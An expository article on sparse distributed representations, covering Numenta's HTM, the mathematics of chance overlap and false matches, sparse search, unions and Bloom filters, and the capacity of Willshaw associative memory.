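# Sparse distributed representations: a common data format for learning machines, and the evidence from cortex

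## What a sparse distributed representation is

A sparse distributed representation (SDR) is a long vector, usually of 0s and 1s, in which only a few elements are active and the set of active elements carries the meaning. The idea comes from the study of the brain. At any moment, some neurons in a population fire strongly, while most fire little or not at all. A vector can record this state with one element per neuron, set to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The same notation works for the units of an artificial neural network.

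The main advocates of SDRs are Jeff Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a Californian company that builds software modelled on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. They believe that the neocortex uses such vectors for everything it handles, from the pitch of a sound to a plan of action, and that learning machines could use them for any kind of input. Numenta's learning system, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), uses SDRs throughout.

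### Dense, local and sparse distributed codes

A code assigns a pattern of active elements to each item that a system has to tell apart. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, sorts codes by how many of their elements are active at once. A local code gives each item its own element, as a computer keyboard gives each letter its own key. A dense code uses a large share of its elements for each item, typically about half. ASCII, which turns each letter into a short string of bits, is dense. An SDR is close to a local code because each item has only a small set of active elements, but as in a dense code, one element can belong to the sets of many items.

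| Item | Dense code (2 elements) | Local code (4 elements) | SDR (20 elements, 3 active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 00 | 1000 | 01000 01000 00001 00000 |
| dog | 01 | 0100 | 01000 01000 00000 00100 |
| car | 10 | 0010 | 00010 00000 10000 10000 |
| truck | 11 | 0001 | 00010 00000 10000 00001 |

The dense code is by far the shortest, but its individual elements have no meaning. Dog and truck both have the second element on only because of the order in which someone numbered the items. In the local code, every element has a meaning, but no two items share an active element, so the code for cat is as different from the code for dog as it is from the code for truck. In the SDR, cat and dog share elements 2 and 7, which might stand for "has fur" and "lives in a house". Car and truck share elements 4 and 11, which might stand for "has wheels" and "has an engine".

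The overlap of two codes is the number of elements active in both. For binary vectors x and y, it equals the dot product, the sum of xᵢyᵢ over all elements. Cat and dog have an overlap of 2, while cat and car have an overlap of 0. There is no need to store the zeros, because the list [2, 7, 15] describes the cat completely. *Sparse Distributed Representations (SDRs)*, an introductory page on Numenta's forum, points out that two SDRs can be compared by looking for numbers that appear in both lists.

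Sparseness alone does not make the overlap informative. If each item were assigned three of the 20 elements at random, the code would be just as sparse and one could still check whether a given item was present, but any overlap between cat and dog would be an accident. Földiák credits the neuroscientist Horace Barlow with the alternative, in which each element stands for a meaningful feature and an item's code is the combination of features that apply to it. The overlap then shows how similar two items are, the shared elements show in what respect, and a new item gets a sensible code from features the system already has. Numenta's definition also requires every bit of an SDR to have a meaning. Foldiak and Endres (2008) caution in *Sparse coding* that similarity is not a property of the code itself, because it depends on how one interprets the code in relation to the world. Someone has to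 choose which features matter, or some procedure has to learn them.

The choice of code also affects learning. With a local code, a single layer of connections can learn to link an item to a response in one trial. What it learns about one item doesn't disturb what it has learned about others, but it doesn't carry over to similar items either. Földiák regards this lack of generalisation as a serious problem, because a system that discriminates finely enough never meets exactly the same pattern twice. Dense codes generalise automatically, but their patterns interfere with one another, learning takes many trials, and the system can hold only one item at a time. In Földiák's comparison, sparse codes allow fast learning, generalise where codes overlap, and let the system hold several items at once. This comparison is qualitative and comes from a handbook article, and not everyone agrees with it.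 *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* treats a lower capacity for generalisation as an especially troublesome drawback of sparse codes.

### How many codes there are

A dense code with n elements can use every combination of 0s and 1s, so it has 2^n possible patterns. A local code has n. An SDR code with exactly w active elements has n choose w, or n! / (w! (n − w)!).

| Code | Formula | n = 20 | n = 2,048 |
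|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2^n | 1,048,576 | about 3.2 × 10^616 |
| Local | n | 20 | 2,048 |
| SDR | n choose w | 1,140 (w = 3) | 2.37 × 10^84 (w = 40) |

The figure of 2.37 × 10^84 comes from *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*. In that paper, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) compare it with the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The activity fraction, w/n, is the share of elements active at once. It is 15% in the toy example and about 2% for 40 active elements out of 2,048. HTM systems typically have activity fractions of 0.05% to 2%. Földiák calls this number the "activity ratio". Ahmad and Hawkins call it "sparsity", which can mislead because a sparser code then has a lower sparsity.

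An SDR can carry less information than a dense vector of the same length because few of its elements are active. A dense vector of 2,048 elements can carry 2,048 bits. An SDR of that length with 40 active elements has 2.37 × 10^84 possible patterns, so it can carry at most about 280 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. When a system converts dense input into sparse form, many possible inputs therefore have to share a code. Numenta's *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011), the white paper that introduced the current form of HTM, gives an example with 20,000 input bits, of which 5,000 might be on at one time and 9,000 at another. The system converts them into 10,000 elements, of which about 200 are active every time.

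Numenta argues that the loss of capacity has no practical effect, because a system will only ever meet a minuscule fraction of the possible inputs. This seems right. Foldiak and Endres estimate that about 40 binary neurons are enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own code, so a code with room for 280 bits will not run out. But if the number of available codes is never the bottleneck, having a huge number of them is not a strong argument for SDRs, and dense codes have far more anyway. The more important limits are how many codes a system can tell apart when there is noise, and how many a memory can store before it starts to confuse them.

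### Binary and graded codes

Real neurons fire at different rates, so anyone who wants to represent them with a vector of 0s and 1s has to impose the two states. Foldiak and Endres describe two ways to do this. One is to cut time into windows so short that each holds at most one spike. The other is to count spikes over a longer window and call a neuron active when the count passes a threshold. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, simply model each cell as on or off at a given instant, and the "n choose w" formula depends on that simplification.

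In a graded code, each element has a strength, and the code is sparse when a few large values carry the information and the rest lie near zero. *Cortical coding*, a review by Rolls, reports sparse distributed codes with graded firing rates in the primate inferior temporal visual cortex, hippocampus, orbitofrontal cortex and insula. The distribution of rates is close to exponential, with many weak responses, fewer strong ones and no gap between them. The activity fraction of a piece of cortex therefore depends partly on the firing rate above which the experimenter counts a neuron as active. The dot product works for graded values as well as binary ones, and Rolls considers it a plausible way for neurons to read the code.

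### Three things with similar names

"Sparse coding" often means a method of fitting data. Given an image patch x, the method finds basis elements φᵢ and coefficients aᵢ so that the sum of aᵢφᵢ is close to x while most of the coefficients are at or near zero. It does this by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, commonly the sum of their absolute values. The coefficients form a graded sparse code, so the method is one way of making something like an SDR, but many SDRs are made without fitting. Földiák uses "sparse coding" more broadly, for any representation by a small set of active neurons.

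Sparse distributed memory is a design for a computer-like memory with very long addresses. In the basic model in Kanerva's *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (1993), the addresses and stored words might be 1,000 bits long. These are dense, because 0s and 1s are equally likely, but the storage locations are sparse, with only a million scattered among 2^1,000 possible addresses. The memory does contain one SDR, a vector that records which locations an address activates. About 445 of its million elements are on.

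A network has high weight sparsity when most of its possible connections are zero, regardless of how many units are active. Ahmad and Hawkins's 2016 model uses separate vectors for connections and activity. The first marks which cells connect to a given stretch of dendrite, the branch on which a neuron receives its inputs. About 20 to 300 cells do, out of thousands of candidates. The second marks which of the candidates are firing now. Both vectors are sparse in the model, but a network can have sparse connections without sparse activity, or the reverse.

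### Where the idea came from

The idea of an SDR comes from theories of perception and from work on associative memories, which return a stored pattern when given part of it, or a pattern paired with it. In 1972 Barlow proposed five "dogmas" linking single neurons to sensation, the second of which is that the senses aim to represent a stimulus as fully as possible with as few active neurons as possible (listed in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the hologram, then a popular model of associative memory. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, worked out one such device, a network that passes 1s and 0s along a set of lines, and found that the models that performed well were those storing highly redundant messages. A message is redundant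 when it carries far less information than its lines could, as an SDR does with its 280 bits on 2,048 elements. Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, calculated how much such memories can hold, for instance more than 6,500 bits in a grid of 10,000 one-bit storage elements. Kanerva's 1988 book on sparse distributed memory described very long binary vectors geometrically, as points in a space where two points picked at random are almost always far apart.

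Hawkins and Ahmad came to these ideas late. They briefly called their algorithms "fixed-density distributed representations" before publishing the first version of the HTM white paper with Donna Dubinsky in November 2010. Their 2015 paper openly draws on Kanerva's intuitions and on the analysis of Bloom filters, a 1970 technique for testing whether an item belongs to a set. Their main addition was the breadth of the claim.

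### The argument for a common format

The claim amounts to an argument in four steps.

1. The cortex represents all information in sparse patterns of activity.
2. Simple operations can compare and store such patterns reliably.
3. A suitable procedure can turn any data into such patterns.
4. So a learner that works on such patterns can work on any data.

Hawkins (2012) followed much the same sequence in a conference talk, *Computing Like the Brain*. He said that the neocortex appears to run a single algorithm for sight, hearing and touch, and that it uses SDRs. He then described Numenta's product Grok, which uses encoders to turn raw data streams into SDRs before learning from them. The Numenta white paper mentions radar, infrared, financial market data, weather, web traffic and text as possible inputs.

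Step 1 is empirical. In 2015 Ahmad and Hawkins wrote that a wealth of evidence "demonstrates" that cortical regions represent all information this way. The 2016 version of the claim is weaker. It says that the evidence "suggests" that the neocortex uses sparse patterns, and it omits the word "all". The studies they cite cover a wide range of areas, from early hearing, vision and touch to the planning of movement, but finding sparse activity in many areas doesn't show that the cortex represents all information this way. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* goes further and calls the experimental support questionable. Finding that few neurons fire also doesn't show that the brain uses the set of firing neurons as its code.

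Step 2 is mathematical. The calculation treats unrelated codes as random draws and finds, by counting, the chance that two of them match by accident. That chance depends on the length of the vectors, the number of active elements and the overlap that counts as a match, and it can be extremely small. Whether codes made from real data behave like random draws is again an empirical question.

Step 3 is easy if any code will do, because there are 2.37 × 10^84 codes and each item can be given a random one. To be useful, though, the encoding must be designed so that similar data get overlapping codes, which is harder. In *Encoding Data for HTM Systems*, Purdy (2016) writes that designers must first understand which aspects of their data should count towards similarity, and that it is not always possible to make an encoder whose overlaps rank every pair of inputs correctly. Associative memory presents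 a related difficulty. According to *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023), Palm's kind of memory needs codes so sparse that it is extremely difficult to apply to real data.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. If the mathematics is sound and the encoders exist, the conclusion holds for machines regardless of what the cortex does. The cortex serves as a precedent. If one sheet of tissue handles sight, speech and movement with one kind of code, then one kind of code is enough for at least one learner. The precedent matters because "can work on any data" is ambiguous. Steps 2 and 3 establish at most that a learner can take in any data and tell the items apart. Whether it learns anything worth knowing from them depends on the learner and the encoder, and only experiments can settle that.

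## Overlap as a measure of similarity

In the toy code for animals and vehicles, only related items shared active elements. In longer codes, two unrelated items will sometimes share an active element by chance, so an overlap is evidence of similarity only when it is larger than chance would usually produce. HTM systems therefore set a match threshold, θ, and treat two codes as matching if their overlap is θ or more.

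A threshold allows two kinds of error. A false match is an overlap of θ or more between the codes of unrelated items. A missed match is an overlap below θ between two codes for the same thing, usually because noise has damaged one of them. Lowering θ reduces missed matches but increases false ones. The case for SDRs depends on whether some values of θ keep both errors rare.

### How much overlap arises by chance

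Take a fixed code x with w of its n elements active, and draw a second code y at random from all the codes with w active elements. To build a y that shares exactly b active elements with x, one picks b of the w elements that are active in x, then picks the other w − b from the n − w elements that are inactive in x. Writing C(n, w) for "n choose w", there are C(w, b) ways to do the first and C(n − w, w − b) ways to do the second. In their 2015 paper, Ahmad and Hawkins call the resulting collection of codes the overlap set of x. Its size, divided by the number of all possible codes, is the chance of an overlap of exactly b:

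P(b) = C(w, b) × C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the odds of getting b numbers right in a lottery. It is widely used to calculate how much overlap to expect by chance. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna et al., 2025) applies it to circuits, the sets of connections inside a language model that carry out a particular task. The paper uses it to find how much two circuits would overlap if their connections were picked at random.

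A false match is any overlap from θ up to w, so its probability is the sum P(θ) + P(θ + 1) + … + P(w). The sum is short enough to calculate by hand for a small code with n = 1,024 and w = 4, which has 45,545,029,376 possible patterns.

| Overlap with x | Number of codes | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44,836,514,595 | 98.4% |
| 1 | 4 × C(1,020, 3) = 705,392,560 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 6 × C(1,020, 2) = 3,118,140 | 1 in 14,606 |
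| 3 | 4 × 1,020 = 4,080 | 1 in 11.2 million |
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 45.5 billion |

With θ = 2, the last three rows count as matches. They add up to 3,122,221 codes, or 1 in 14,587.

At that rate, a system that compared each new input with 10,000 stored codes would find at least one false match for about half of all unrelated inputs. Using more active elements makes false matches rarer. In the table below, θ stays at half of w, so every row tolerates the loss of half the active elements.

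| n | w | θ | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 14,587 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5 | about 1 in 150 million |
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 9.3 × 10^−14 |
| 2,048 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 × 10^−26 |

Increasing the number of active elements from 4 to 20 reduces the chance of a false match to below 1 in 10^13. Two random codes share w²/n elements on average. For n = 1,024, this average rises from 0.016 elements when w = 4 to only 0.39 when w = 20, while the threshold rises from 2 to 10. Each additional shared element is also much less likely than the last. When w = 20, an overlap of 11 is about 110 times rarer than an overlap of 10, so nearly all false matches share exactly 10 elements.

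The vector also has to be long. With n = 64, w = 4 and θ = 2, the chance of a false match is 1.7%. If half of the 64 elements are active and θ is 16, the chance rises to 60%, because 16 is the expected overlap between two random codes.

### What a threshold buys

A code can lose up to w − θ of its active elements and still match the original. If w = 40 and θ = 20, noise can switch off any 20 active elements and the code will still match. Elements that noise wrongly switches on don't reduce the overlap, but they do make the damaged code more likely to match something else.

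This tolerance makes false matches much more likely, but they remain very rare. For n = 1,024 and w = 20, the chance of a false match is 1.8 × 10^−42 at θ = 20, where only identical codes match. It rises to 9.9 × 10^−23 at θ = 14 and to 9.3 × 10^−14 at θ = 10. Lowering θ from 20 to 10 therefore raises the error rate by nearly 29 orders of magnitude, yet the resulting rate is still so low that it hardly matters.

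It can spend some of the remaining margin on a longer list of stored codes. If the memory holds M codes separately, the chance that a random input matches any of them is at most M times the chance for one. Ahmad and Hawkins give the example of a billion stored codes with n = 1,024, w = 21 and θ = 14. Each code can lose a third of its active elements, and a random input has less than one chance in 10^12 of matching anything on the list. (A union, which merges many codes into one vector, has much tighter limits.)

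All this concerns damage to the code after encoding. A small disturbance in the data before encoding could produce a completely different code, and no reasonable threshold would match the new code to the original. Tolerance to that kind of noise has to come from the encoder.

### Recognising a pattern from a sample of it

A detector doesn't need to check every active element. In their 2016 paper, Ahmad and Hawkins consider a population of 10,000 cells in which a pattern consists of 300 active ones. A detector, which in their model is a short stretch of dendrite, connects to only 30 of those 300 cells and responds when at least 12 of the 30 are active. The chance that it responds to an unrelated pattern follows from the same counting argument. With s connections and a active cells, it is the sum from b = θ to b = s of

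C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a)

A random pattern with 3% of cells active will activate 0.9 of the 30 connections on average, so an overlap of 12 is far above average. The probability of an overlap of 12 or more is 2.3 × 10^−11. Ahmad and Hawkins give "about one in 10^12", which is too low by a factor of more than 20. The formula gives roughly their figure at θ = 13, so they may have counted only overlaps greater than 12.

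*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) contains a larger error. Its example is a population of 200,000 cells, of which 2,000 are active. A detector with 10 connections that needs all 10 to be active has a false-match chance of 9.8 × 10^−21, which the paper gives correctly. Doubling the connections to 20 while keeping θ at 10 lets the detector tolerate the loss of half its inputs. The paper gives the false-match chance for this case as 1.6 × 10^−18, but its formula gives 1.6 × 10^−15. The extra tolerance therefore multiplies false matches by about 170,000, rather than the 160 implied by the printed numbers. Neither error damages the argument, since both corrected figures are still tiny, but anyone using these numbers in a design should recompute them.

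A detector can also miss a pattern when some of the pattern's cells fail to fire. Suppose 60 of the 300 cells fail. The 30-connection detector misses the pattern only if at least 19 of its own 30 cells are among those 60. The chance of that is about 4 × 10^−8, which agrees with the 2016 paper's "smaller than one in 10^7". If half of the 300 cells fail, the detector misses the pattern about 9% of the time.

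A detector that samples a pattern's active cells is less reliable than one connected to all of them. A detector connected to all 300 cells, with a threshold of 120, still responds after losing any 180 of them. A detector with 30 connections and a threshold of 12, the same 40%, is guaranteed to respond only if no more than 18 of the 300 cells fail. If more fail, its response depends on which ones. But it needs only a tenth of the connections and is still very unlikely to respond to a random pattern. Raising its threshold θ to 15 allows a million such detectors, each for a different pattern, to run side by side with only about one chance in a billion that any of them responds to a random input.

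The 9% figure also applies to a related pattern that shares 150 of the 300 active cells. The detector cannot distinguish this pattern from the original with half its cells missing, so it will respond to the related pattern about 91% of the time. Whether this is an error or a useful generalisation depends on what the two patterns represent. Making the detector more tolerant of noise also makes it more likely to confuse similar items.

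### What sparsity adds to high dimension

Much of this would also be true of long dense vectors. *Hyperdimensional computing* is a family of methods that represent information with vectors of a thousand elements or more, many of them dense. In *Creating Intelligence*, a proposal for building machine intelligence on sparse binary sets, Overmann (2026) acknowledges that dense and sparse vectors share attractive properties, including that random ones are nearly unrelated and that they survive the loss of a few hundred bits.

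Dense vectors can also be compared extremely reliably. Two random binary vectors of 10,000 elements, with 0 and 1 equally likely, almost always differ in 47% to 53% of positions, according to *Hardware Optimizations of Dense Binary Hyperdimensional Computing* (2018). Even at n = 1,024, two random dense vectors have less than one chance in 10^58 of agreeing in three quarters of their positions. A dense vector with a quarter of its bits flipped, which is halfway to random, still has a much smaller risk of a false match than an SDR of the same length with 20 active elements. Reliable comparison is therefore a poor reason to prefer sparse codes if the system can read every element.

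Sparsity keeps false matches rare even when a detector has few connections. If 128 of 4,000 cells are active, a random pattern sets off a detector with 24 connections and θ = 12 about once in 10^12 times. If half of the cells are active, this happens 58% of the time, and enlarging the population makes no difference. The comparison is a little unfair to dense codes because the detector ignores inactive cells, which carry as much information as active ones in a dense code. A detector that checked for both could work, but it would need roughly 170 connections to match the false-match rate of the 30-connection detector while tolerating errors in a quarter of its inputs.

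SDRs can also be compared quickly. A program that stores each SDR as a sorted list of active positions can find an overlap in a number of steps proportional to w, however long the vector is. This saving comes from sparsity, though Ahmad and Hawkins present it as an advantage of overlap over standard distance measures, which typically take time proportional to n. The choice of measure makes little difference for binary codes. When both codes have w active elements, the Hamming distance (the number of positions in which two vectors differ) equals 2w minus twice the overlap, so it can be computed just as quickly. The saving is also smaller in practice than the ratio of n to w suggests, because an ordinary processor compares 64 bits at once and can get through a 2,048-bit vector in 32 steps. Lists are clearly faster at the upper end of Numenta's range, with 40 active elements out of 65,536.

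Sparsity can save more computation when a program searches a large collection. An *inverted index* keeps, for each element, a list of the stored items in which that element is active. To answer a query, the program reads only the lists for the query's active elements. Paria, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing FLOPs to Learn Efficient Sparse Representations*, show that if element j is active in a share pⱼ of items, the expected number of multiplications per stored item is the sum of pⱼ² over all elements. If all elements are active equally often, this equals w²/n, which is also the average chance overlap. For n = 1,024 and w = 20 it is 0.39, against 1,024 multiplications for a dense vector of that length. It can be less than one because most stored items share no active elements with the query, so the program skips them.

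Paria and colleagues point out that counting multiplications exaggerates the gain, because the caches and parallel units of ordinary processors suit dense arithmetic better. They still measured a speedup of around 50 times, without a significant loss of accuracy, when they used sparse embeddings instead of dense ones to find a face among a million distractors. Embeddings are the learned vectors a neural network uses to represent its inputs. However, the system used the sparse embeddings only to draw up a shortlist, which it then ranked using dense vectors.

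More recent experiments on graphics processors show a similar pattern. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that search time depends on the number of active elements, so a long sparse vector takes about as long to search as a dense vector with only that many elements. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared dense text embeddings of 4,096 numbers with sparse ones. With 2 active elements, searching a database of a million entries was about 300 times faster, but the average score across six kinds of text task fell from 70.0 to 58.4. With 64, the search was still more than 20 times faster, and the score was 68.1. These codes are graded rather than binary, but the time needed to compare them still depends on the number of active elements.

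### When unrelated codes are not independent

Every false-match figure so far depends on the assumption that the codes of unrelated items are independent random draws in which each element is equally likely to be active. Ahmad and Hawkins state this assumption in their 2016 paper. They checked their false-match formula by simulation, with 100 million comparisons for each setting, and the results were virtually identical to the theory. But the program also drew its vectors at random, so the simulation confirms the algebra without testing the assumption.

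Overlap may be a poor measure of similarity because some features apply much more often than others. In a code for animals, the element for "has legs" would be active for most items and the element for "has a pouch" for very few. Two animals chosen at random would often both have legs, so sharing that feature is weak evidence that they are alike.

In the example with n = 1,024, w = 4 and θ = 2, suppose that two of the four active elements always come from the same eight, while the other two come from the remaining 1,016. The activity fraction is unchanged. But there are only 28 ways to choose two elements from eight, so two unrelated items have a 1 in 28 chance of sharing the same pair, which is enough for a match. Including the rarer ways of reaching an overlap of 2 raises the chance of a match to about 1 in 27, compared with 1 in 14,587 when all elements are equally likely to be active.

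The sum of pⱼ² is a quick check for this kind of failure, because it is the average overlap between two independently chosen items and is lowest when all elements are active equally often. In the example it rises about 32-fold, from 0.016 to 0.50, but false matches rise more than 500-fold.

The elements must also be independent of one another, not just used equally often. Suppose the 1,024 elements come in 512 fixed pairs, and the two members of a pair are always active together, as "has feathers" and "has a beak" nearly would be. An item with four active elements then consists of two pairs. Every element is still active equally often, and the average overlap is still 0.016, but two unrelated items now match whenever they share a single pair, which happens about one time in 128. The formula has to use the number of independent active elements, which here is two.

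In codes from real systems, some units do become active more often than others. The spatial pooler is the part of HTM that turns input into SDRs with a fixed fraction of active units. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2017), in *The HTM Spatial Pooler*, tested one on 100 random inputs. Before learning, about 30% of its units were not active for any input, while a few were active far more often than the rest. They correct this with boosting, which makes a unit easier to activate if it has recently been less active than its neighbours. After learning with boosting, almost every unit was active for about 2% of inputs.

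The same group then used the system to predict the number of taxi passengers in New York. A spatial pooler trained without boosting left a large share of its units unused and predicted about as well as a random, untrained one. One trained with boosting predicted best. This supports the idea that uneven use of units does harm, although prediction error is only an indirect sign of false matches, and boosting does not directly address units that tend to be active together.

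Embeddings trained to be sparse have the same problem. Paria and colleagues found that the usual sparsity penalty did not spread activity evenly, and in one of their two networks activity was very uneven at every level of sparsity. They replaced it with a penalty based on the sum of pⱼ², which gave more even use and better accuracy for a given search time. In the method that Guo and colleagues set out to improve, 70% of elements were never active when each code had 4 active elements, and 90% were never active when it had 2. Guo and colleagues reduced the second figure to about 20%. Unused elements reduce the vector's effective length without anyone noticing. If 90% of 1,024 elements are unused, the effective n is about 102, and with w = 4 and θ = 2 the chance of a false match is 1 in 147.

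The number of active cells can also vary from one input to the next. If a pattern activates 600 cells instead of 300, the detector with 30 connections and θ = 12 becomes about 2,700 times more likely to respond to it by accident. A pattern with unusually few active cells is more likely to go undetected. Cui and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the fraction of active cells fixed.

Ahmad and Hawkins accept that correlation increases overlap, but believe that sparse codes are robust enough to cope. In support they point to their analysis of damaged patterns, which shows that a detector still works when much of its pattern is missing. That analysis is about missed matches, whereas the danger from correlation is false ones. (They also argue that correlation between cortical neurons is low, which is a separate, empirical matter.)

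A better defence is that larger codes can lose a lot of reliability and still be useful. If half of the active elements in the code with n = 1,024, w = 20 and θ = 10 always come from 40 favourites, each favourite is active for a quarter of all items, as in the smaller example. The chance of a false match then rises from about 1 in 10^13 to about 1 in 5 million. That is about two million times what the formula predicts, but still low enough for many purposes, so Ahmad and Hawkins are probably right that SDRs can tolerate a fair amount of unevenness. For codes made from real data, it would be safer to measure the overlaps between items known to be unrelated and choose θ from those.

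## Storing many patterns

A system can keep its SDRs in a list and compare each new input with every entry. At the error rates given in the last section, this works for a billion codes or more, but the list and the time needed to scan it grow with every item. Several memory designs avoid this growth by letting codes share storage, but such a memory can hold only a limited number of codes before it starts to confuse them.

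### Several codes in one vector

A union is one vector that holds several codes. Its active elements are all those that are active in any of the codes. In the toy code for animals and vehicles, cat is [2, 7, 15] and truck is [4, 11, 20], so their union is [2, 4, 7, 11, 15, 20]. An item matches if enough of its active elements are on in the union.

Adding a code to the union can switch elements on but never off, so all w elements of a stored code stay on and the code always matches. The union can also give false matches, because it does not record which elements came from the same code. For example, the code [2, 4, 11], for fur, wheels and an engine, would match perfectly although nobody stored it.

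The risk is easy to calculate for random codes. A given element is inactive in one code with probability 1 − w/n, and inactive in all M codes with probability (1 − w/n)^M. It is on in the union otherwise. An unrelated code matches perfectly only if all w of its active elements are on, which has a probability of about

(1 − (1 − w/n)^M)^w

Ahmad and Hawkins derive this in their 2015 paper, but the last step of their equation 13 is misprinted as (1 − (w/n)^M)^w. With n = 1,024, w = 20 and M = 20, the printed version gives a false-match probability of almost 1. Their worked figures use the correct formula.

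For those values, 32.6% of the union's elements are on, so the chance of a false match is about 0.326^20, or 1.8 × 10^−10. With 40 codes, 54.6% are on and the chance is about 5.5 × 10^−6. The last column below uses a threshold of 14, so a code can lose six of its 20 active elements and still match.

| Codes in the union | Elements on | False match, θ = 20 | False match, θ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
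| 10 | 18% | 1.1 × 10^−15 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 20 | 33% | 1 in 5.4 billion | 1 in 1,470 |
| 40 | 55% | 1 in 182,000 | 12% |
| 80 | 79% | 1 in 102 | 90% |

Unions are much less tolerant of noise than separate codes. If a program kept the same 20 codes in a list, the chance of a false match at θ = 14 would be about 2 × 10^−21. Longer vectors make false matches in a union much rarer. At θ = 18, a union of 20 codes has a false-match chance of about 1 in 6 million when n = 1,024 and about 1 in 230 billion when n = 2,048.

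HTM uses unions for prediction, among other things. When several inputs could come next, the system can represent all of them in one vector and check the actual input against it. This takes perhaps a few dozen codes, which a union can hold, but a union can't replace a long-term memory.

The calculation closely resembles that for a Bloom filter, which also represents a set by switching on a few positions for each member. A Bloom filter picks each position independently, so an item occasionally gets fewer than w distinct positions, while an SDR always has exactly w. More importantly, a Bloom filter gives similar items unrelated positions, so it can only test for exact membership. With a good encoder, a union of SDRs can also respond to items that resemble its members.

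According to the theory of Bloom filters, false matches for a given n and M are rarest when about half of the vector is on. For 20 codes in 1,024 elements, that means about 35 active elements per code rather than 20. The same fraction appears in the memory described next.

### Willshaw's associative memory

In 1969, Willshaw and colleagues introduced a memory that stores pairs of codes. One code in each pair, the cue, retrieves the other, the target. The memory is a grid of connections between n input elements and n output elements. Each connection is either on or off, and all are off initially.

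1. To store a pair, the memory switches on the connection between every active element of the cue and every active element of the target. With w active elements in each, that is w² connections, some of which may already be on.
2. To recall, the user activates the cue. Each output element counts how many of its connections to active inputs are on.
3. An output element becomes active if its count reaches w, the number of active elements in the cue.

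Every element of the correct target passes this test, because storing the pair switched on all w connections it needs. An error occurs when storing other pairs has connected an output element outside the target to all the active inputs.

This uses the union again, once for each of the n output elements. An output element's connections are the union of the cues from every pair whose target contains that element. Step 3 tests whether the new cue is in each element's union.

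With 2,048 elements and 11 active, a program can recall a target by taking the grid rows for the cue's 11 active elements and keeping the outputs that are on in all of them. A processor can get through each row in 32 steps, so recall takes about 352 steps. This number stays the same however many pairs the memory holds, because the program doesn't search through them.

### How much the grid can hold

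Suppose the memory has stored M random pairs. Each pair switches on a given connection with probability w²/n², so the share of connections that are on is

p = 1 − (1 − w²/n²)^M ≈ 1 − exp(−Mw²/n²)

Each of the nearly n output elements that should be inactive becomes active with probability p^w. Willshaw set the limit at one wrong element per recall, so n × p^w = 1, or w = log₂ n / log₂(1/p). Rearranging the formula for p gives M = (n²/w²) × ln(1/(1 − p)).

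A target with w active elements carries roughly w × log₂ n bits when n is large. Multiplying by M and dividing by the n² connections gives the information stored per connection:

ln(1/(1 − p)) × log₂(1/p)

This capacity is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 bits, and w = log₂ n. Palm's analysis in *On associative memory* established this capacity rigorously and gave a figure of more than 688,000 bits for a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses*, find that capacity stays above half its maximum for any p between 0.1 and 0.9.

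With n = 2,048, log₂ n is exactly 11. Setting w = 11 and filling half the grid gives

M = ln 2 × 2,048² / 11² ≈ 24,000 pairs

with about one wrong extra element per recall. The grid has 4.2 million one-bit connections. Each target carries log₂ C(2,048, 11), or about 96 bits, so the pairs hold about 2.3 million bits, or 0.55 per connection. This falls short of 0.69 because the estimate of w × log₂ n, here 121 bits, counts the 11 elements as if their order mattered. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* puts the best w slightly lower, at log₂ n − 2. For this grid, that raises the stored information by between 1% and 2%.

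The memory fails abruptly when it is overfull. With 30,000 pairs stored, a recall returns about five wrong elements along with the 11 right ones. With 48,000, it returns about 86 wrong elements. The errors affect every pair, including those stored first. Limiting the memory to about 13,800 pairs reduces the expected number of wrong elements to one per hundred recalls.

The grid can store very few pairs if the codes are dense. If half of the 2,048 elements were active in every code, each pair would switch on a quarter of the connections, and the grid would reach one error per recall after about ten pairs.

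### What reliability costs

The figure of ln 2 is a limit for very large networks and assumes a perfect cue. Dubreuil and colleagues point out that at maximum capacity, the network cannot recall any stored pattern from a cue that contains an error. If the network must recall every stored pattern exactly, rather than nearly all of them, the limit falls from 0.69 to 0.23 bits per connection.

Willshaw calculated how much efficiency a grid with a million inputs and a million outputs loses when it must tolerate noisy cues. The best efficiency is 55% with perfect cues. It falls to 22% if cues lack a fifth of their proper elements and a fifth of their active elements are wrong, and to 6% if both shares are a half. Wrongly active elements do more harm than missing ones.

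Making the grid tolerate damage similarly reduces its capacity. The undamaged memory holds about two billion pairs, with 17 active elements in each code. If it has to work after losing a tenth of its switched-on connections, it can hold only about 370 million pairs, with 31 active elements in each code. Willshaw also found that the efficiency halves, even in a very large network, when the network must complete a pattern from an arbitrary part of it, because the memory must then work with many different cues for the same pattern.

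The memory therefore gives up some capacity to gain robustness. Willshaw conceded that an ordinary computer store with a hash table, which computes an item's location from its address, can reach the theoretical maximum efficiency. He argued for a distributed memory on the grounds that a conventional store handles inaccurate addresses and damaged locations poorly.

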